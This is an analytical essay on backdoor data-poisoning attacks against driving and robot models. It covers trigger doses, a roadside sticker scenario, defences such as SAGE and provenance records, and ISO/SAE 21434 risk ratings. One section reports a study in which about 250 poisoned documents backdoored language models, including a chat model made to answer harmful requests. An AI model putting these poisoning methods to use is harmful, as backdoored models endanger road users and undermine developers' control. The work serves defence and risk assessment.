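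At first, similar movements, such as a single car overtaking, also triggered the backdoor. Chen and colleagues then added similar scenes in which the target car behaved normally. For the version with two overtaking cars, this reduced the failure rate in such scenes from 100% to at most 11%. A real fleet constantly records ordinary overtaking, and those recordings would probably narrow the backdoor in the same way. If the attacker's manoeuvre looked too much like normal traffic, the recordings might also prevent the model from learning the backdoor at all.

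*BadDreamer* needs no changes to the recorded driving actions. It targets a model that predicts the next four video frames from the previous four. The attacker adds a delivery rider in yellow to the first four frames but not to the next four, so the model learns to predict that the rider will disappear. A second model, trained only on unaltered drives, then plans the car's path using the first model's internal representation of the future.

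With 5% of the video clips poisoned, the rider vanished from all four predicted frames in 92.5% of tests. In 86.2%, the rider vanished and the planned path also continued ahead when the car should have slowed or stopped. Both mistakes occurred together in 12.5% of tests with an unpoisoned model. The trigger was fairly specific. Both mistakes occurred together in 24.6% of tests with a rider in blue and 31.4% with a yellow bicycle.

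The researchers compared planned paths on recorded video and did not let the system drive. A car that replans many times a second might still react as the rider gets closer, unless every new prediction also omits the rider. Someone on the street would also struggle to produce the training clips, because real riders don't disappear between frames. If a rider turned off behind a parked van at the same place every day, the video would show the turn, and the model could learn to predict the turn instead of a disappearance.

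Across these studies, the attackers need the following access:

| Study | Backdoor trigger | What the attacker rewrites | Controls training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Object and a word | Images, instructions and movements | No |
| Huang and colleagues | Object | Images and movements | Yes |
| Guo and colleagues | Arm's starting pose | Starting pose and movements | No |
| An and colleagues | Everyday detail of the scene | Movements and, for some triggers, images | Yes |
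| Bühler and Schutera | Word | Video, instructions and movements | No |
| Ni and colleagues | Everyday object | Images and written advice | Yes |
| Chen and colleagues | Movements of other cars | Traffic, the car's actions and rewards | No |
| *BadDreamer* | Rider in yellow | First four frames of each clip | No |

### Could a bystander influence the recorded behaviour?

A bystander can't rewrite this data but can affect what drivers do while the cameras record. If drivers regularly brake or swerve when a certain object is in view, the recordings will accurately link the object to that reaction. An attacker could later place the object where the same reaction would be dangerous.

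*Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies* (Kalra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence that a model would learn such a link. The experiment used a simple car-racing game with five possible actions, and another AI program supplied the demonstrations. The attacker added a small red square to some of the frames in which the driver accelerated and left every recorded action unchanged.

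Marking 5% of the acceleration frames, or 2.31% of all frames, made the model accelerate in about 96% of frames with the square, compared with 31% for a model without the backdoor. In normal driving, it scored an average of 839 points, almost the same as the other model's 841.

The effect on the race depended on timing. When the square appeared in 100 frames chosen at random, the average score fell only from 833 to 795. When it appeared in up to 100 frames in which the model predicted a different action, such as a turn, with very high confidence, the score fell to −4,732. A wrong action at such a moment can take the car into situations that the demonstrations didn't cover, where it makes more mistakes. The attacker had to read the model's output during the race to find those moments. Someone at the roadside would have to guess them, though a sharp bend is an obvious choice.

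This attacker still has full access to the dataset. They see the recorded actions before choosing which frames to mark, and they put an identical square in the same corner each time. None of these robot and driving studies tested whether an attacker could plant a backdoor through unaltered recordings by placing a real object and provoking a reaction. The attack with simulated billboards beside traffic lights left the recordings unaltered, but it exploited the labels for the lights, not the driver's actions.

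A real object would be a much less precise cue than the red square. If it is in view for four seconds and the driver brakes only during the last one, three quarters of the frames that contain it show no braking, so a model that picks the most likely action would usually drive on. The link between the object and braking would be stronger if the object appeared just before the driver reacted, or if the model also used the object's distance.

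The recording will often show the real reason for the reaction as well as the trigger object. If a driver brakes because someone steps into the road, the model can learn to brake for the person, which also fits thousands of other recordings. The object then adds little to the model's predictions, just as a sticker adds little when the model can read the sign. The object is a more useful clue when the cameras don't capture the real reason, such as a car horn.

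Bystanders can also provoke only some kinds of behaviour. They can easily make a driver brake or swerve, but would find it very hard to get many drivers to accelerate towards a person with a balloon. The most plausible result is therefore a car that brakes or swerves for no good reason. This could still cause a crash, but attackers who write the actions themselves have a much freer choice of behaviour. Similarly, someone near a remotely operated robot might make the operator stop or pull the arm back, but could hardly make them demonstrate a different task.

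Models that learn from rewards may be less exposed than those that only copy recorded behaviour. A driver who brakes for no visible reason makes less progress, so the recording would probably receive a lower reward, and a bystander can't change that reward the way Chen and colleagues did. But if the driver brakes to avoid a person, the reward might be high.

The way fleets select data could help the attacker. GM's software and the *HelloWorld* team's rules both pick out hard braking, so a recording of a driver provoked into braking hard is more likely to reach the training set than one of an uneventful drive past a sticker. Provoking drivers is also more likely to attract attention, because repeatedly making them brake hard on a public road is dangerous and the cars' cameras may record whoever does it.

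## How many poisoned examples are needed, and whether a roadside attacker could supply them

Even if a placed object gets a useful label or provokes a useful reaction, the developer has to train on enough of the recordings for the model to learn from them. Published experiments differ widely in the percentage of training images that was enough, but much less in the number of images. Wenger and colleagues concluded that an attacker has to poison 15% to 25% of a set of face photographs, while *CleanCLIP* (2023) reports a working backdoor from 0.0025% of the training images. The counts were about 76 to 143 photographs in the face study and 75 images in *CleanCLIP*.

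### The doses in published experiments

The table below lists the amounts of poisoned data that researchers tried, which are not necessarily the smallest that would work. It includes two studies not mentioned so far. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* (2023) poisoned small photographs that were hard for the model to classify. *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) used the same collection of three million captioned web images as *CleanCLIP*.

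| Study | Poisoned share | Poisoned examples | Labels or actions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wenger and colleagues, faces | 15–25% | About 76–143 photographs | Wrong | 98–100% at the higher dose for six of seven objects (VGG16) |
| Guo and colleagues, robot arm | 10% | 10 of 100 recordings per task | Rewritten | Arm failed about 90–98% of the time |
| Patel and colleagues, billboards | 8% of traffic lights | About 3,000 of 37,200 images | Correct | Accuracy fell from 98% to 77% |
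| *Narcissus*, ordinary trigger | About 7% | About 3,500 of 50,000 images | Correct | Over 90% |
| Kalra and colleagues, racing game | 2.3% | Not reported | Correct | 96% |
| Han and colleagues, traffic cones | 0.6–2.8% | 20–100 images | Wrong | Direction off by about 16–25° |
| Huang and colleagues, real arm | 1% | 2 recordings beside 200 per task | Rewritten | 58% |
| Bühler and Schutera, trigger word | 0.9% | 3 recordings beside 320 | Rewritten | Arm failed in every trial |
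| Dao and colleagues, plain object | 0.2–0.3% | 26–30 photographs | Correct | 0.1% at most |
| *Stealthy Backdoor Attack via Confidence-driven Sampling* | 0.1% | 50 of 50,000 images | Wrong | 92% |
| *Narcissus*, optimised trigger | 0.05% | 25 of 50,000 images | Correct | 97% |
| Chen and colleagues, edited sunglasses | 0.01% | 57 of about 600,000 images | Wrong | Over 90% |
| Carlini and Terzis | 0.01% | 300 of 3 million images | Wrong captions | 50% |
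| *CleanCLIP* | 0.0025% | 75 of 3 million images | Wrong captions | 95% |

The image count for the billboards assumes that the simulated car filmed each light equally often.

Six of these studies paired images with wrong labels or captions. Their poisoning rates differ by a factor of 10,000, but the number of poisoned images ranges only from 20 to 300. The attacks in the robot studies seem to need even fewer examples, but each example is a recording that contains hundreds of frames.

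Some poisoning rates are largely conventional. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (2026) uses a 20% rate for its own robot attacks and for its repeat of Guo and colleagues' attack, which originally used 10%. It tests two other attacks at 2%, the rate in their original papers.

### Why the doses differ

Much of the difference comes from dataset size. Wenger and colleagues fine-tuned existing networks on only 428 clean photographs, so a hundred poisoned ones made up a large share. Fine-tuning usually uses less data than training from scratch, so the same number of poisoned examples makes up a larger percentage, but fine-tuning doesn't necessarily require more of them.

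Whether the labels are correct makes a much bigger difference to the number required. With an ordinary trigger, *Narcissus* needed about 3,500 correctly labelled images to exceed 90%, while 50 wrongly labelled images were enough in the confidence-sampling study on the same dataset. The optimised trigger in *Narcissus* removed the disadvantage of using correct labels, but that attacker could edit the image files.

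The trigger's appearance also matters when the labels stay the same. In the racing game, Kalra and colleagues marked the same share of frames with each trigger, but a red square worked 96% of the time and a square of grey noise 80%. *BackdoorVLM* (2025), which tests models that answer questions about images, reports that several image triggers worked poorly at a poisoning rate of 1% but reliably at about 5%.

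Ordinary training choices can change an attack's success rate even if the number of poisoned examples stays the same. Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, retested attacks that alter training images so that a model misclassifies one chosen picture. When they added random flips and crops during training, one attack's success rate fell from 92% to 51% and another's from 88% to 19%. They also found that attacks that poisoned the same share of the training data could have very different success rates depending on the size of the dataset, and concluded that this share is a poor basis for comparing attacks.

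### Does the share matter, or the number?

Collecting a lot of data gives a large fleet some protection if a backdoor needs a fixed share of that data. If the backdoor needs a fixed number of examples instead, collecting more ordinary recordings doesn't help, and a bigger fleet may drive past the trigger more often.

The largest test of this question used text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, so the larger models saw far more clean text. They also trained extra versions of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text,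 followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish.

Every size of model learned to produce gibberish after the trigger phrase when its training text included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The models also learned the backdoor at similar stages of training, after processing about the same number of poisoned documents.

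Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in two other settings. They continued training a model with 6.9 billion parameters so that a trigger would make it switch from English to German. Poisoning rates from 0.1% to 5% gave similar results once the model had seen the same number of poisoned examples. They also fine-tuned a chat model to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

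The simple two-class model used earlier for the sticker suggests why. In that model, pictures without the sticker don't change the sticker's weight, however many are added. But real networks use the same parameters for many purposes, so ordinary data can still interfere with a backdoor. Huang and colleagues found that updates from normal and poisoned robot demonstrations conflicted 68% of the time in ordinary mixed training. Li and colleagues found that longer training first strengthened their robot backdoor and then weakened it, probably because the normal data gained influence. Souly and colleagues also saw the language-switching backdoor fade slowly when they continued training on clean text alone.

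Carlini and Terzis ran the closest equivalent experiment for images. They trained a model to match pictures with captions, after pasting a small patch into some of the pictures and giving those pictures captions that suited the attack. To save computation, they measured the backdoor's strength by how similar the model's representations of two patched pictures were, not by how often the attack succeeded. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or three million. With 75, it kept its strength in datasets of up to a million images but was weaker at two and three million.

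They also tested the effect of the patch's position. With 75 poisoned images, the model learned a patch that was always in the same corner, but not one whose position varied. With more than about 300, varied positions gave a stronger backdoor than a fixed position. A sticker recorded by passing cars appears in many positions and sizes, so an attacker may need hundreds of poisoned images rather than dozens, unless the developer first crops each image to the sign.

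Nobody appears to have run a comparable test on driving or robot data. Bühler and Schutera say it is an open question whether the number of poisoned examples needed for robots stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. The shared LeRobot collection had about 22,900 recordings, so matching their 1% poisoning rate would take about 230 poisoned ones. If the count mattered and the percentage did not, three poisoned recordings might be enough.

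Even if the number of poisoned examples needed does not grow with the dataset, this would help an attacker who can only place objects in the environment much less than one who can edit the data. In the main experiment by Souly and colleagues, the clean text did not include the trigger followed by normal writing, so nothing directly contradicted the poisoned documents. A fleet that films a stickered stop sign also collects correctly labelled pictures of that sticker, which contradict the wrongly labelled ones. The total size of the dataset may then matter little, but the share of stickered signs with wrong labels still matters a great deal.

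### An estimate for one stickered stop sign

The number of useful images from one sign can be written as

useful images = N × u × k × q

where N is the number of times fleet cars pass the sign, u is the chance that a pass leads to an upload the developer keeps, k is the number of frames kept from each upload and q is the chance that a frame gets the label the attacker wants. The remaining images, N × u × k × (1 − q), teach the model to read the stickered sign correctly. For simplicity, this counts any other label as correct.

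No developer has published these figures for a placed object, so the values here are illustrative. Suppose fleet cars pass the sign 2,000 times, the developer keeps recordings from 5% of those passes and uses three frames from each, and 10% of the frames get the wrong label. Of the resulting 300 images, 30 would train the model to make the attacker's intended error and 270 would train it against that error. In a training set of a million sign images, those 30 would be 0.003%.

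Thirty images fall within the range of 20 to 300 in the wrong-label experiments, so the number alone doesn't rule out the attack. The 270 correct labels are a more serious obstacle, because a model that treats all 300 images alike should give "speed limit" a probability of only about 10%.

Changing one factor at a time gives these results:

| Change | Useful images | Images that teach the opposite | Share with the attacker's label |
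|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 270 | 10% |
| Ten times as many passes, uploads or frames per upload | 300 | 2,700 | 10% |
| A tenth as many passes or uploads | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| 1% mislabelled | 3 | 297 | 1% |
| 60% mislabelled | 180 | 120 | 60% |

Passes, uploads and frames determine how many images there are, but only the labelling rate, q, changes the ratio of useful to opposing images, which is q / (1 − q). Ten times as many passes gives the attacker ten times as many useful images, but also gives the developer ten times as many correct ones. The labelling rate therefore matters most, and 10% is probably a high estimate for a small sticker that leaves the sign easy to read. The upload rate is the most uncertain factor, and it could be zero if no upload rule responds to the scene.

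The outcome also depends on whether the labelling mistakes are random or consistent, even if the average stays at 30 useful images. If mistakes were independent from one recording to the next, about ten of the 100 recordings would have the wrong label, and the chance of more than 50 would be negligible. If instead there were a 10% chance that the labelling model misreads this particular sticker every time, there would be a 90% chance of no useful images and a 10% chance of 300, with no correctly labelled images to contradict them. Because every car films the same sticker, the mistakes are probably correlated, but not perfectly.

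### What would shift the balance

If the attacker put the stickers on speed limit signs instead, all 300 images would be useful with correct labels, but the stickers would probably have to appear in a large share of that class. If the developer has 50,000 pictures of that sign, 300 is only 0.6%. Reaching the 70% that ordinary triggers needed in the *Narcissus* tests would take 35,000 images, or about 230,000 passes at the same rates. The 70% comes from tests on small photographs of animals and vehicles, so it is only a rough guide to road signs.

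The same 300 images make up a much larger share of the training data for a rare sign. If the developer has only 400 pictures of an unusual sign and 300 of them show the sticker, the attacker has poisoned 75% of that sign's examples. A model trained on so few examples may also classify the sign with less confidence, even without the sticker.

Adapting a model to a single city has a similar effect. In a local set of 10,000 sign images, 300 stickered ones make up 3%, compared with 0.03% in a set of a million. The billboards affected 8% of the traffic lights in their simulated town, and matching that share in the local set would take 800 images, or about 5,300 passes. The comparison is loose, because the billboards showed a different picture for each colour and the original model read the new town's lights badly. A smaller dataset doesn't help the attacker when honest people label stickered stop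 signs correctly, because the wrong labels are still 10% of the stickered images.

Robot datasets can be smaller. Guo and colleagues had 100 recordings of 30 seconds for each task, so each recording was 1% of that task's data. An object left on a workbench for an afternoon could appear in a large part of such a dataset. However, the operator would still demonstrate the right movements. Someone could also watch all 100 recordings in 50 minutes.

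Leaving stickers up longer, or putting them on more signs, increases the number of passes but also the chance that someone notices. Suppose 20 fleet cars pass a sign each day, and each day there is a 1% chance that someone removes the sticker. The sticker would stay up for 100 days on average, long enough for the 2,000 passes in the estimate, but the chance of it lasting that long is only about 37%.

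Twenty signs would give the same 2,000 passes in five days, with more varied backgrounds. If removals are independent, the chance that all 20 stickers survive those five days is again about 37%, but identical stickers on 20 signs would probably look more suspicious than one. The 230,000 passes needed for the common speed limit sign would take about 11,500 days of display in total across all signs, and people would remove about 115 stickers over those days.

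## Detection, prevention and how safety standards rate the risk

An attacker who has to leave a sticker on a public sign for weeks leaves physical evidence that a developer can find, unlike someone who edits dataset files. The cars that record the sticker usually also record the place and time. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* lists GPS coordinates among the metadata of driving datasets. An engineer who suspects one picture could therefore retrieve every other recording of that sign, find the day the sticker appeared and send someone to look at it.

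Correct labels also help the defender. In the estimate for one stickered stop sign, 30 images had the attacker's label and 270 had the right one. If the 30 were relabeled correctly, all 300 images would train the model against the backdoor. Deleting all 300 would remove the poisoned images, but also the 270 that already train against it.

All of this depends on someone first picking the sign out from millions of ordinary recordings.

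### Caps, records and label checks before training

A developer can limit how many images of one place, or from one week, enter a training set. A cap of 20 images per sign would reduce the 300 images in the estimate to 20, about two of them mislabeled. The cap has a larger effect on attacks that rely on correct labels. In the earlier calculation, such an attack needed 35,000 images to reach 70% of the pictures of a common speed limit sign, so under the cap the attacker would have to put stickers on 1,750 signs.

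A cap doesn't change the share of wrong labels, since it removes right and wrong ones alike. It also helps little with a type of sign found in only a few places, or with a robot that always works at the same bench, because the developer may need every recording in those cases.

A provenance record lists which vehicle made a clip, where and when, which upload rule selected it, who or what labelled it, and which models trained on it. If the record includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, the developer can detect later edits by someone with write access, but not a roadside attack, because the attacker's recordings are genuine. A developer who finds a stickered sign can then use the record to trace which clips and models it affected. Privacy law may limit what the record can include, because developers have to remove details that identify people, and a precise location can be one.

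Location records also make it possible to compare labels. Several recordings of one sign should all have the same label. If each of n recordings has an independent chance q of being mislabelled as one particular wrong class, the chance that the labels disagree is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ − qⁿ

For q = 10%, this is 65% with ten recordings and almost 100% with a hundred. But if the labelling model misreads the sticker every time, the labels agree and the check finds nothing. The developer would then have to compare the labels with a map or older recordings, which would show a stop sign where the new labels show a speed limit sign.

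A separately trained model can also check the labels. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* describes an automated checker that uses two general-purpose models, SAM to outline objects and OpenCLIP to match images with text. Such a checker adds protection only if the sticker doesn't also fool it.

### Looking for objects that predict too much

If every label is correct, a developer has to look for suspicious patterns instead of errors. One simple measure, called lift, compares how often a label occurs with an object to how often it occurs overall:

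lift(o, y) = P(y | o) / P(y)

Here o is the object and y is the label or recorded action. If speed limit signs make up 20% of all sign images, a sticker that appears only on them has a lift of 5. Each picture on the simulated billboards had a lift of about 3, because it always appeared with the same colour, and the three colours were roughly equally common. If drivers brake hard in 1% of all clips but in 30% of those with a certain object, the lift is 30.

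A person then has to decide which of these links make sense. Brake lights on the car ahead also predict braking, and a model should learn that. Coincidences add more false alarms. An object seen only five times has a 0.03% chance of being on a speed limit sign every time, so a million such objects would produce about 320 false alarms. Requiring a minimum number of sightings would remove most of these but still flag the attacker's object, which has to appear often to have any effect.

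*Proactive Disentangled Modeling of Trigger-Object Pairings for Backdoor Defense* (2025) proposes a related search of the training data before the final model is trained. Its system learns separate representations of triggers and of the objects that carry them. Most defences discard flagged images, which loses the information about which trigger was on which object. That information could help a fleet operator work out what the attacker wanted, because a sticker found only on speed limit signs suggests a different plan from one found only on stop signs.

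Existing tools handle stickers better than other types of trigger. According to the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), defences tuned to small, visible patches work well against sticker-style backdoors but can fail badly against patterns spread across the whole image. An everyday object such as a traffic cone is harder to handle because it looks ordinary.

*SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the images that attackers had subtly altered while keeping the labels correct. That figure doesn't apply to a real sticker on a sign, which annotators could easily see but could mistake for ordinary vandalism.

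### Cleaning a dataset from a few confirmed examples

SAGE itself is a method for finding the rest of an attack once someone has confirmed a few poisoned images. In its standard form it needs only 22 checked images, two clean ones from each of ten classes and two poisoned ones. It compares every other training image x with these and calculates

score(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, vⱼ)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, vⱼ))

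where vⱼ is a checked image, gⱼ is 1 if that image is poisoned and 0 if it is clean, and sim measures how alike a network's representations of the two images are. The number τ sets how much more the closest matches count. An image equally similar to all 22 would score 2/22, or 9%. SAGE removes images that score 50% or more, so an image has to be clearly closer to the poisoned examples.

The researchers trained the comparison network on a separate collection of photographs in about 30 minutes, then checked 50,000 images in four minutes. They tested it on CIFAR-10 against four clean-label backdoor attacks, each with 1% of the training images poisoned. One was Narcissus. The other three used a fixed trigger (a patch, a blended-in picture or a wave pattern) and chose which images would be most effective to poison. The table gives the attack success rates, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.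 FLARE is a defence that looks for unusual activity in all layers of a network.

| Attack | No defence | SAGE | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% (95%) | 13% (93%) | 5% (54%) |
| Patch | 90% (95%) | 27% (95%) | 7% (55%) |
| Blended picture | 94% (95%) | 46% (95%) | 10% (46%) |
| Wave pattern | 94% (95%) | 34% (94%) | 7% (49%) |

FLARE stopped more of the attacks than SAGE but ruined the model's accuracy. SAGE kept the model accurate but left backdoors that still worked 27% or 46% of the time, which would be unacceptable in a car. Activation Clustering, one of the defences that failed on face accessories, cut the success rate of the Narcissus attack to 4% but left that of the patch attack at 89%.

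SAGE did better against attacks that have no trigger and aim at one chosen picture. On average, it found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images and discarded no more than 2% of the dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, it found only about half the poisoned images, but that still cut the attack's success rate from 30% to 10%.

The choice of clean examples mattered more than their number. In one comparison, SAGE wrongly removed about 180 to 220 clean images when it was given examples from every class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when it was given the same number of examples picked at random.

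All of these triggers were digital. A small physical sticker may hardly change the representation of a whole street scene, so a developer would probably have to compare crops of the signs. Recordings also vary in distance and light, and the researchers warn that an attacker could weaken SAGE by making the poisoned images less alike. SAGE also removed about 0.5% to 1% of the clean images in tests against attacks without a trigger. In a set of a million sign images, it would remove roughly 5,500 to 10,000 clean images to find perhaps 30 mislabelled ones, and some of the removed images might show rare signs that the model needs.

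SAGE also can't start until someone has found a poisoned image. If the trigger is a visible sticker, a developer could then simply search the archive for it, as GM's engineers search for unusual debris, and correct the labels.

### Testing the finished model

Methods that try to reconstruct a trigger from the model did poorly when the triggers were real face accessories. Raj and colleagues argue that earlier methods assumed either a small patch or a noise pattern across the whole image, neither of which an attacker would wear. Their method also covers combinations of accessories that activate a backdoor only together. There seems to be no comparable method for roadside objects.

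A developer can also test objects directly by adding them to pictures the model has never seen and counting how often its answer changes. Removing objects is another test, and would suit the billboards. If the model reads traffic lights less accurately after the developer blanks out the advertisements, it has been relying on the advertisements.

These tests take little computing power. If a backdoor works half the time, five pictures with the right object give a 97% chance of seeing it at least once. Trying 10,000 common objects in 20 scenes each takes 200,000 images. It is harder to include the right object, at a size and position to which the model responds. Doan and colleagues found a gap between digital and physical triggers, which may well work in the other direction too, so a digitally drawn sticker might not activate a backdoor that the model learned from a real one. Developers can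 reduce this problem by cropping test objects from their own recordings, which contain the attacker's real sticker if they contain the attack.

The test pictures should also come from different places than the training pictures, because a model that has learned a shortcut will still give correct answers on recordings from the same streets. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* treats independence between training and test data as a basic requirement and lists using the same city streets for both as a common violation. It found no evidence of this independence in the published descriptions of two major driving datasets, nuScenes and the Waymo Open Dataset.

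Staged release is the last check. The developer first runs the new model in shadow mode and looks at scenes where it disagrees with the old model. A few cars then drive with it before the whole fleet does. If the attacker's stickers are still on the signs, this stage may reveal the attack, because the two models would classify those signs differently. But small trials are slow to find a local problem. If 20 fleet cars pass a stickered sign each day and 1% of the fleet runs the new model, a car running that model passes the sign about once every five days. If the attacker removes the stickers before the release, these tests will not encounter the trigger at all.

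Researchers have tested few of these measures on physical triggers. SAGE has been tested only on digital ones, as have the defences that Wu and colleagues tried on a model with a fluorescent-ink backdoor. Wenger and colleagues used photographs of real accessories, and all four defences they tested performed badly.

The more encouraging results with real objects came from changing the training data, either by adding correctly labelled photographs of other bandanas or by removing the few photographs that supported the sunglasses shortcut. However, the researchers who removed photographs knew exactly what to look for. Caps, provenance records, label comparisons and staged release are supported by arithmetic and engineering judgement rather than by experiments with backdoors.

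### Known incidents

*Testing autonomous vehicles and AI* reported two years ago that no poisoning attack on self-driving cars was known, a finding that doesn't cover robots. It is also weak evidence that nobody has tried. A failed attempt would look like a sticker on a sign, and a successful one might look like an ordinary software error unless an investigator linked the error to the sticker. A developer that discovered an attempt might not publish it.

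### What the standards ask about training data

Of the safety standards, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), usually called ISO/PAS 8800, deals most directly with training data. The August 2024 draft has a chapter on data, which sets out a life cycle in which the developer analyses how a dataset could cause unsafe behaviour, sets requirements for it, and designs, builds, checks and maintains it. Another chapter covers retraining, renewed approval and data from cars in use.

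*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* lists nine properties that the specification expects of a dataset: accuracy, completeness, correctness, independence, integrity, representativeness, temporality (whether the data is still current), traceability and verifiability. A recording of a stickered sign can satisfy most of them. The file is intact, its origin is known, and the label may well be correct. Representativeness is the most likely to suffer, because the sticker appears with one type of sign far more often than it would by chance. A developer who checks the dataset only for missing situations, such as too few night scenes, would not notice this excess of stickered signs.

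ISO's description of the scope covers undesired behaviour caused by inadequate AI outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but doesn't mention deliberate attacks. It also leaves out the development of AI that is not part of the vehicle. This may include the offline models that label the recordings, which are the most important models to fool for an attacker who can only change the physical environment.

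The 2024 edition is still current, but ISO marked it for revision on 10 February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full international standards, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* (definitions and concepts) and *Part 2* (general requirements). Work began in June 2026 on two supporting reports, *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. It is too early to tell whether these projects will cover poisoning.

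ISO 21448, from 2022, covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car is broken, such as a camera system misjudging an unusual scene. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on that standard for AI. If a model learned by accident that a certain sticker means "speed limit", that would be a typical ISO 21448 hazard. Someone could cause the same fault deliberately by planting the sticker, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so the safety and security teams could each reasonably assume the other was handling it.

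The security team works mainly with ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering*, whose current edition dates from 2021. Under it, manufacturers and suppliers identify what needs protection, trace the paths an attacker could take, rate the risk of each path and choose controls. The standard covers the vehicle's electronic systems, so a developer has to decide to include training data among the things to protect.

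Under UN Regulation 155, a manufacturer needs a cybersecurity management system and a risk assessment of the vehicle to get a new vehicle type approved (Breier and Hou, 2026, *Automotive Hardware Attacks*). The regulation doesn't apply in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars. Its annex of threats includes attacks through a manufacturer's servers and staff who abuse their access, which would cover many ways of tampering with a dataset, but a sticker on a public sign touches neither the servers nor the car.

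A draft European standard, *Artificial intelligence – Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, covers high-risk AI systems in general and explicitly names data poisoning among the attacks that developers should prevent, detect and respond to.

Under NIST's 2025 taxonomy, which sets no requirements, the sticker plan is a backdoor poisoning attack on a model's integrity. It counts as clean-label because the attacker doesn't control the labels. That category no longer fits well if the sticker fools the labelling model, because the images then get wrong labels even though the attacker never touched the labels. Gupta and Passerone divide the targets in a vehicle's vision system into data, model and input, and the sticker plan attacks the data through the input.

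### A worked risk rating

ISO/SAE 21434 lets a developer choose how to rate an attack's feasibility. In one of its three example methods, the analyst scores the effort an attack needs on five factors and adds up the scores. Breier and Hou reproduce the values:

| Factor | Scores |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
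| Knowledge of the system | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

The scores below are for two attackers who want a model to misread stop signs that carry a certain sticker. One can only put objects on the street, while the other works for a labelling firm and can change labels and images. The scores are judgements based on the experiments and estimates in earlier sections, and they don't include the wait for the developer's next model.

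| Factor | Roadside attacker | Evidence | Dishonest annotator | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | About 100 days to collect 300 images from one sign, plus time to design an object that gets the wrong label | 4 | Between 20 and 300 wrongly labelled images were enough in six studies |
| Expertise | 6 | Honest labels defeat a plain sticker, so the object has to fool the labelling model | 3 | The method has been public since 2017 |
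| Knowledge | 7 | Upload rules and labelling models are secret, and most stickers designed without inside knowledge failed on commercial cars | 3 | The attacker needs the firm's tools and instructions, but not the model |
| Window | 4 | Anyone can reach a sign, but cars have to record the sticker before someone removes it | 4 | Access lasts as long as the job, and colleagues may review the work |
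| Equipment | 0 | A printed sticker | 0 | An ordinary computer |
| **Total** | **34, very low** | | **14, medium** | |

The developer then combines feasibility with impact. A car that misses a stop sign can kill people, so the impact is severe. On the standard's example scale from 1 to 5, the risk of a severe impact is 2 if feasibility is very low and 4 if it is medium.

The rating has to cover everything the attack needs to succeed, and for the roadside attacker most of the difficulty comes after the sticker is on the sign. Scoring only the act of putting up the sticker would give a total of 0 or 1 and a rating of high, because a layman can do it in a few minutes with standard equipment and no inside knowledge.

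The totals are sensitive to the assumptions. If the roadside attacker used 20 signs and needed only a month, the total would fall from 34 to 21, which is still low feasibility. The annotator's total is one point above the limit for high feasibility, so doing the work in a week would change the rating to high. An outsider who first had to break into the labelling system would have a difficult window of opportunity, raising the total to 20, or low feasibility.

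Publication of an attack could change the roadside rating more than any other factor. Breier and Hou note that the first person to attack a component may need months, while followers only have to repeat the published procedure. If someone published an object that labelling models reliably mislabel, a follower might need a week, moderate skill, no confidential knowledge, a moderate window of opportunity and standard equipment, for a total of 8 and a rating of high. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) gives the same five scores to an attacker who tampers with a vehicle's control signals using only recorded data traffic. The very low rating for the roadside attacker therefore depends on nobody having such an object, and a developer should repeat the rating if one appears.

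The other two example methods would not show this change. One rates attacks only by how the attacker reaches the target, so any attack that needs physical access is rated very low and any attack over a network is rated high. The other uses a formula from software security, and Breier and Hou show that it also rates every physical attack as very low. It is unclear whether a sticker even counts as physical access, since the attacker touches the sign, not the car.

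Even the five factors measure only the effort an attack takes, not its chance of success. A sticker costs so little that someone might try it with a one in a thousand chance that the labels go wrong, and the method has no score for that chance. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack* adds a factor for avoiding detection to one of the standard's risk formulas. An analyst could add a factor for the chance of success in the same way, but nobody has the data to set its value for a placed object.

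*Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) explains that a threat with several attack paths normally gets the rating of the easiest one. For a backdoor in the sign model, the easier path is a dishonest annotator, so adding the roadside attacker doesn't change the rating. If the analyst describes the threat more broadly, as a car that misses a stop sign, the easiest path is to cover or remove the sign, which needs no machine learning. A backdoor is worse than a missing sign because it could work at any junction, in every car with the same model, at a moment the attacker chooses. The analyst has to include these differences in the description of the damage, or the assessment will account only for the simpler attack on the sign.

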